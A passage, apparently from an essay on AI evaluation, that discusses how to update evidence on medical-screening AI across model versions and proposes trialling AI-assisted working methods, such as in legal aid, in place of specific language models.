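One option is to update the evidence without repeating the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 on stored mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given that score was almost the same, at 44.5% against 45.0%. The trial's conclusion that AI is safe enough probably still holds for the new version, but the comparison gives no reason to expect fewer interval cancers, despite the gain on cancers found at screening.

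Trials can also report early. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, describes the safety analysis published on the first 80,033 women separately from the later results. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference just missed statistical significance, but it was enough to show health officials that detection had not fallen, without a five-year wait.

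The amount of evidence needed can also depend on the possible harm. Koyejo notes that formal certificates for AI exist only in narrow fields such as medical devices and aviation, and that regulators elsewhere can keep a system's use limited and reversible while they gather evidence. A screening programme could introduce AI in one region at a time, in random order, and compare the regions during the rollout. An AI tool that only adds a second opinion needs less evidence than one that replaces a radiologist, because people still catch most of its mistakes.

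These answers work well for mammography, where the task stays the same from version to version and everyone agrees on what to count. They are less convincing for a general language model, whose next version may be better at one legal task and worse at another. Williams adds that a model's performance can change even when its name does not.

For such systems, it may make more sense to test a working method in a trial than a particular model. A legal aid office could randomly assign clients to its usual service or to one in which staff use an AI tool and check its work in a set way, then count missed deadlines and lost homes. If the AI service did better, the office could replace the model when a stronger one appeared, rerun its local tests, and repeat the trial only if the staff's job had changed.
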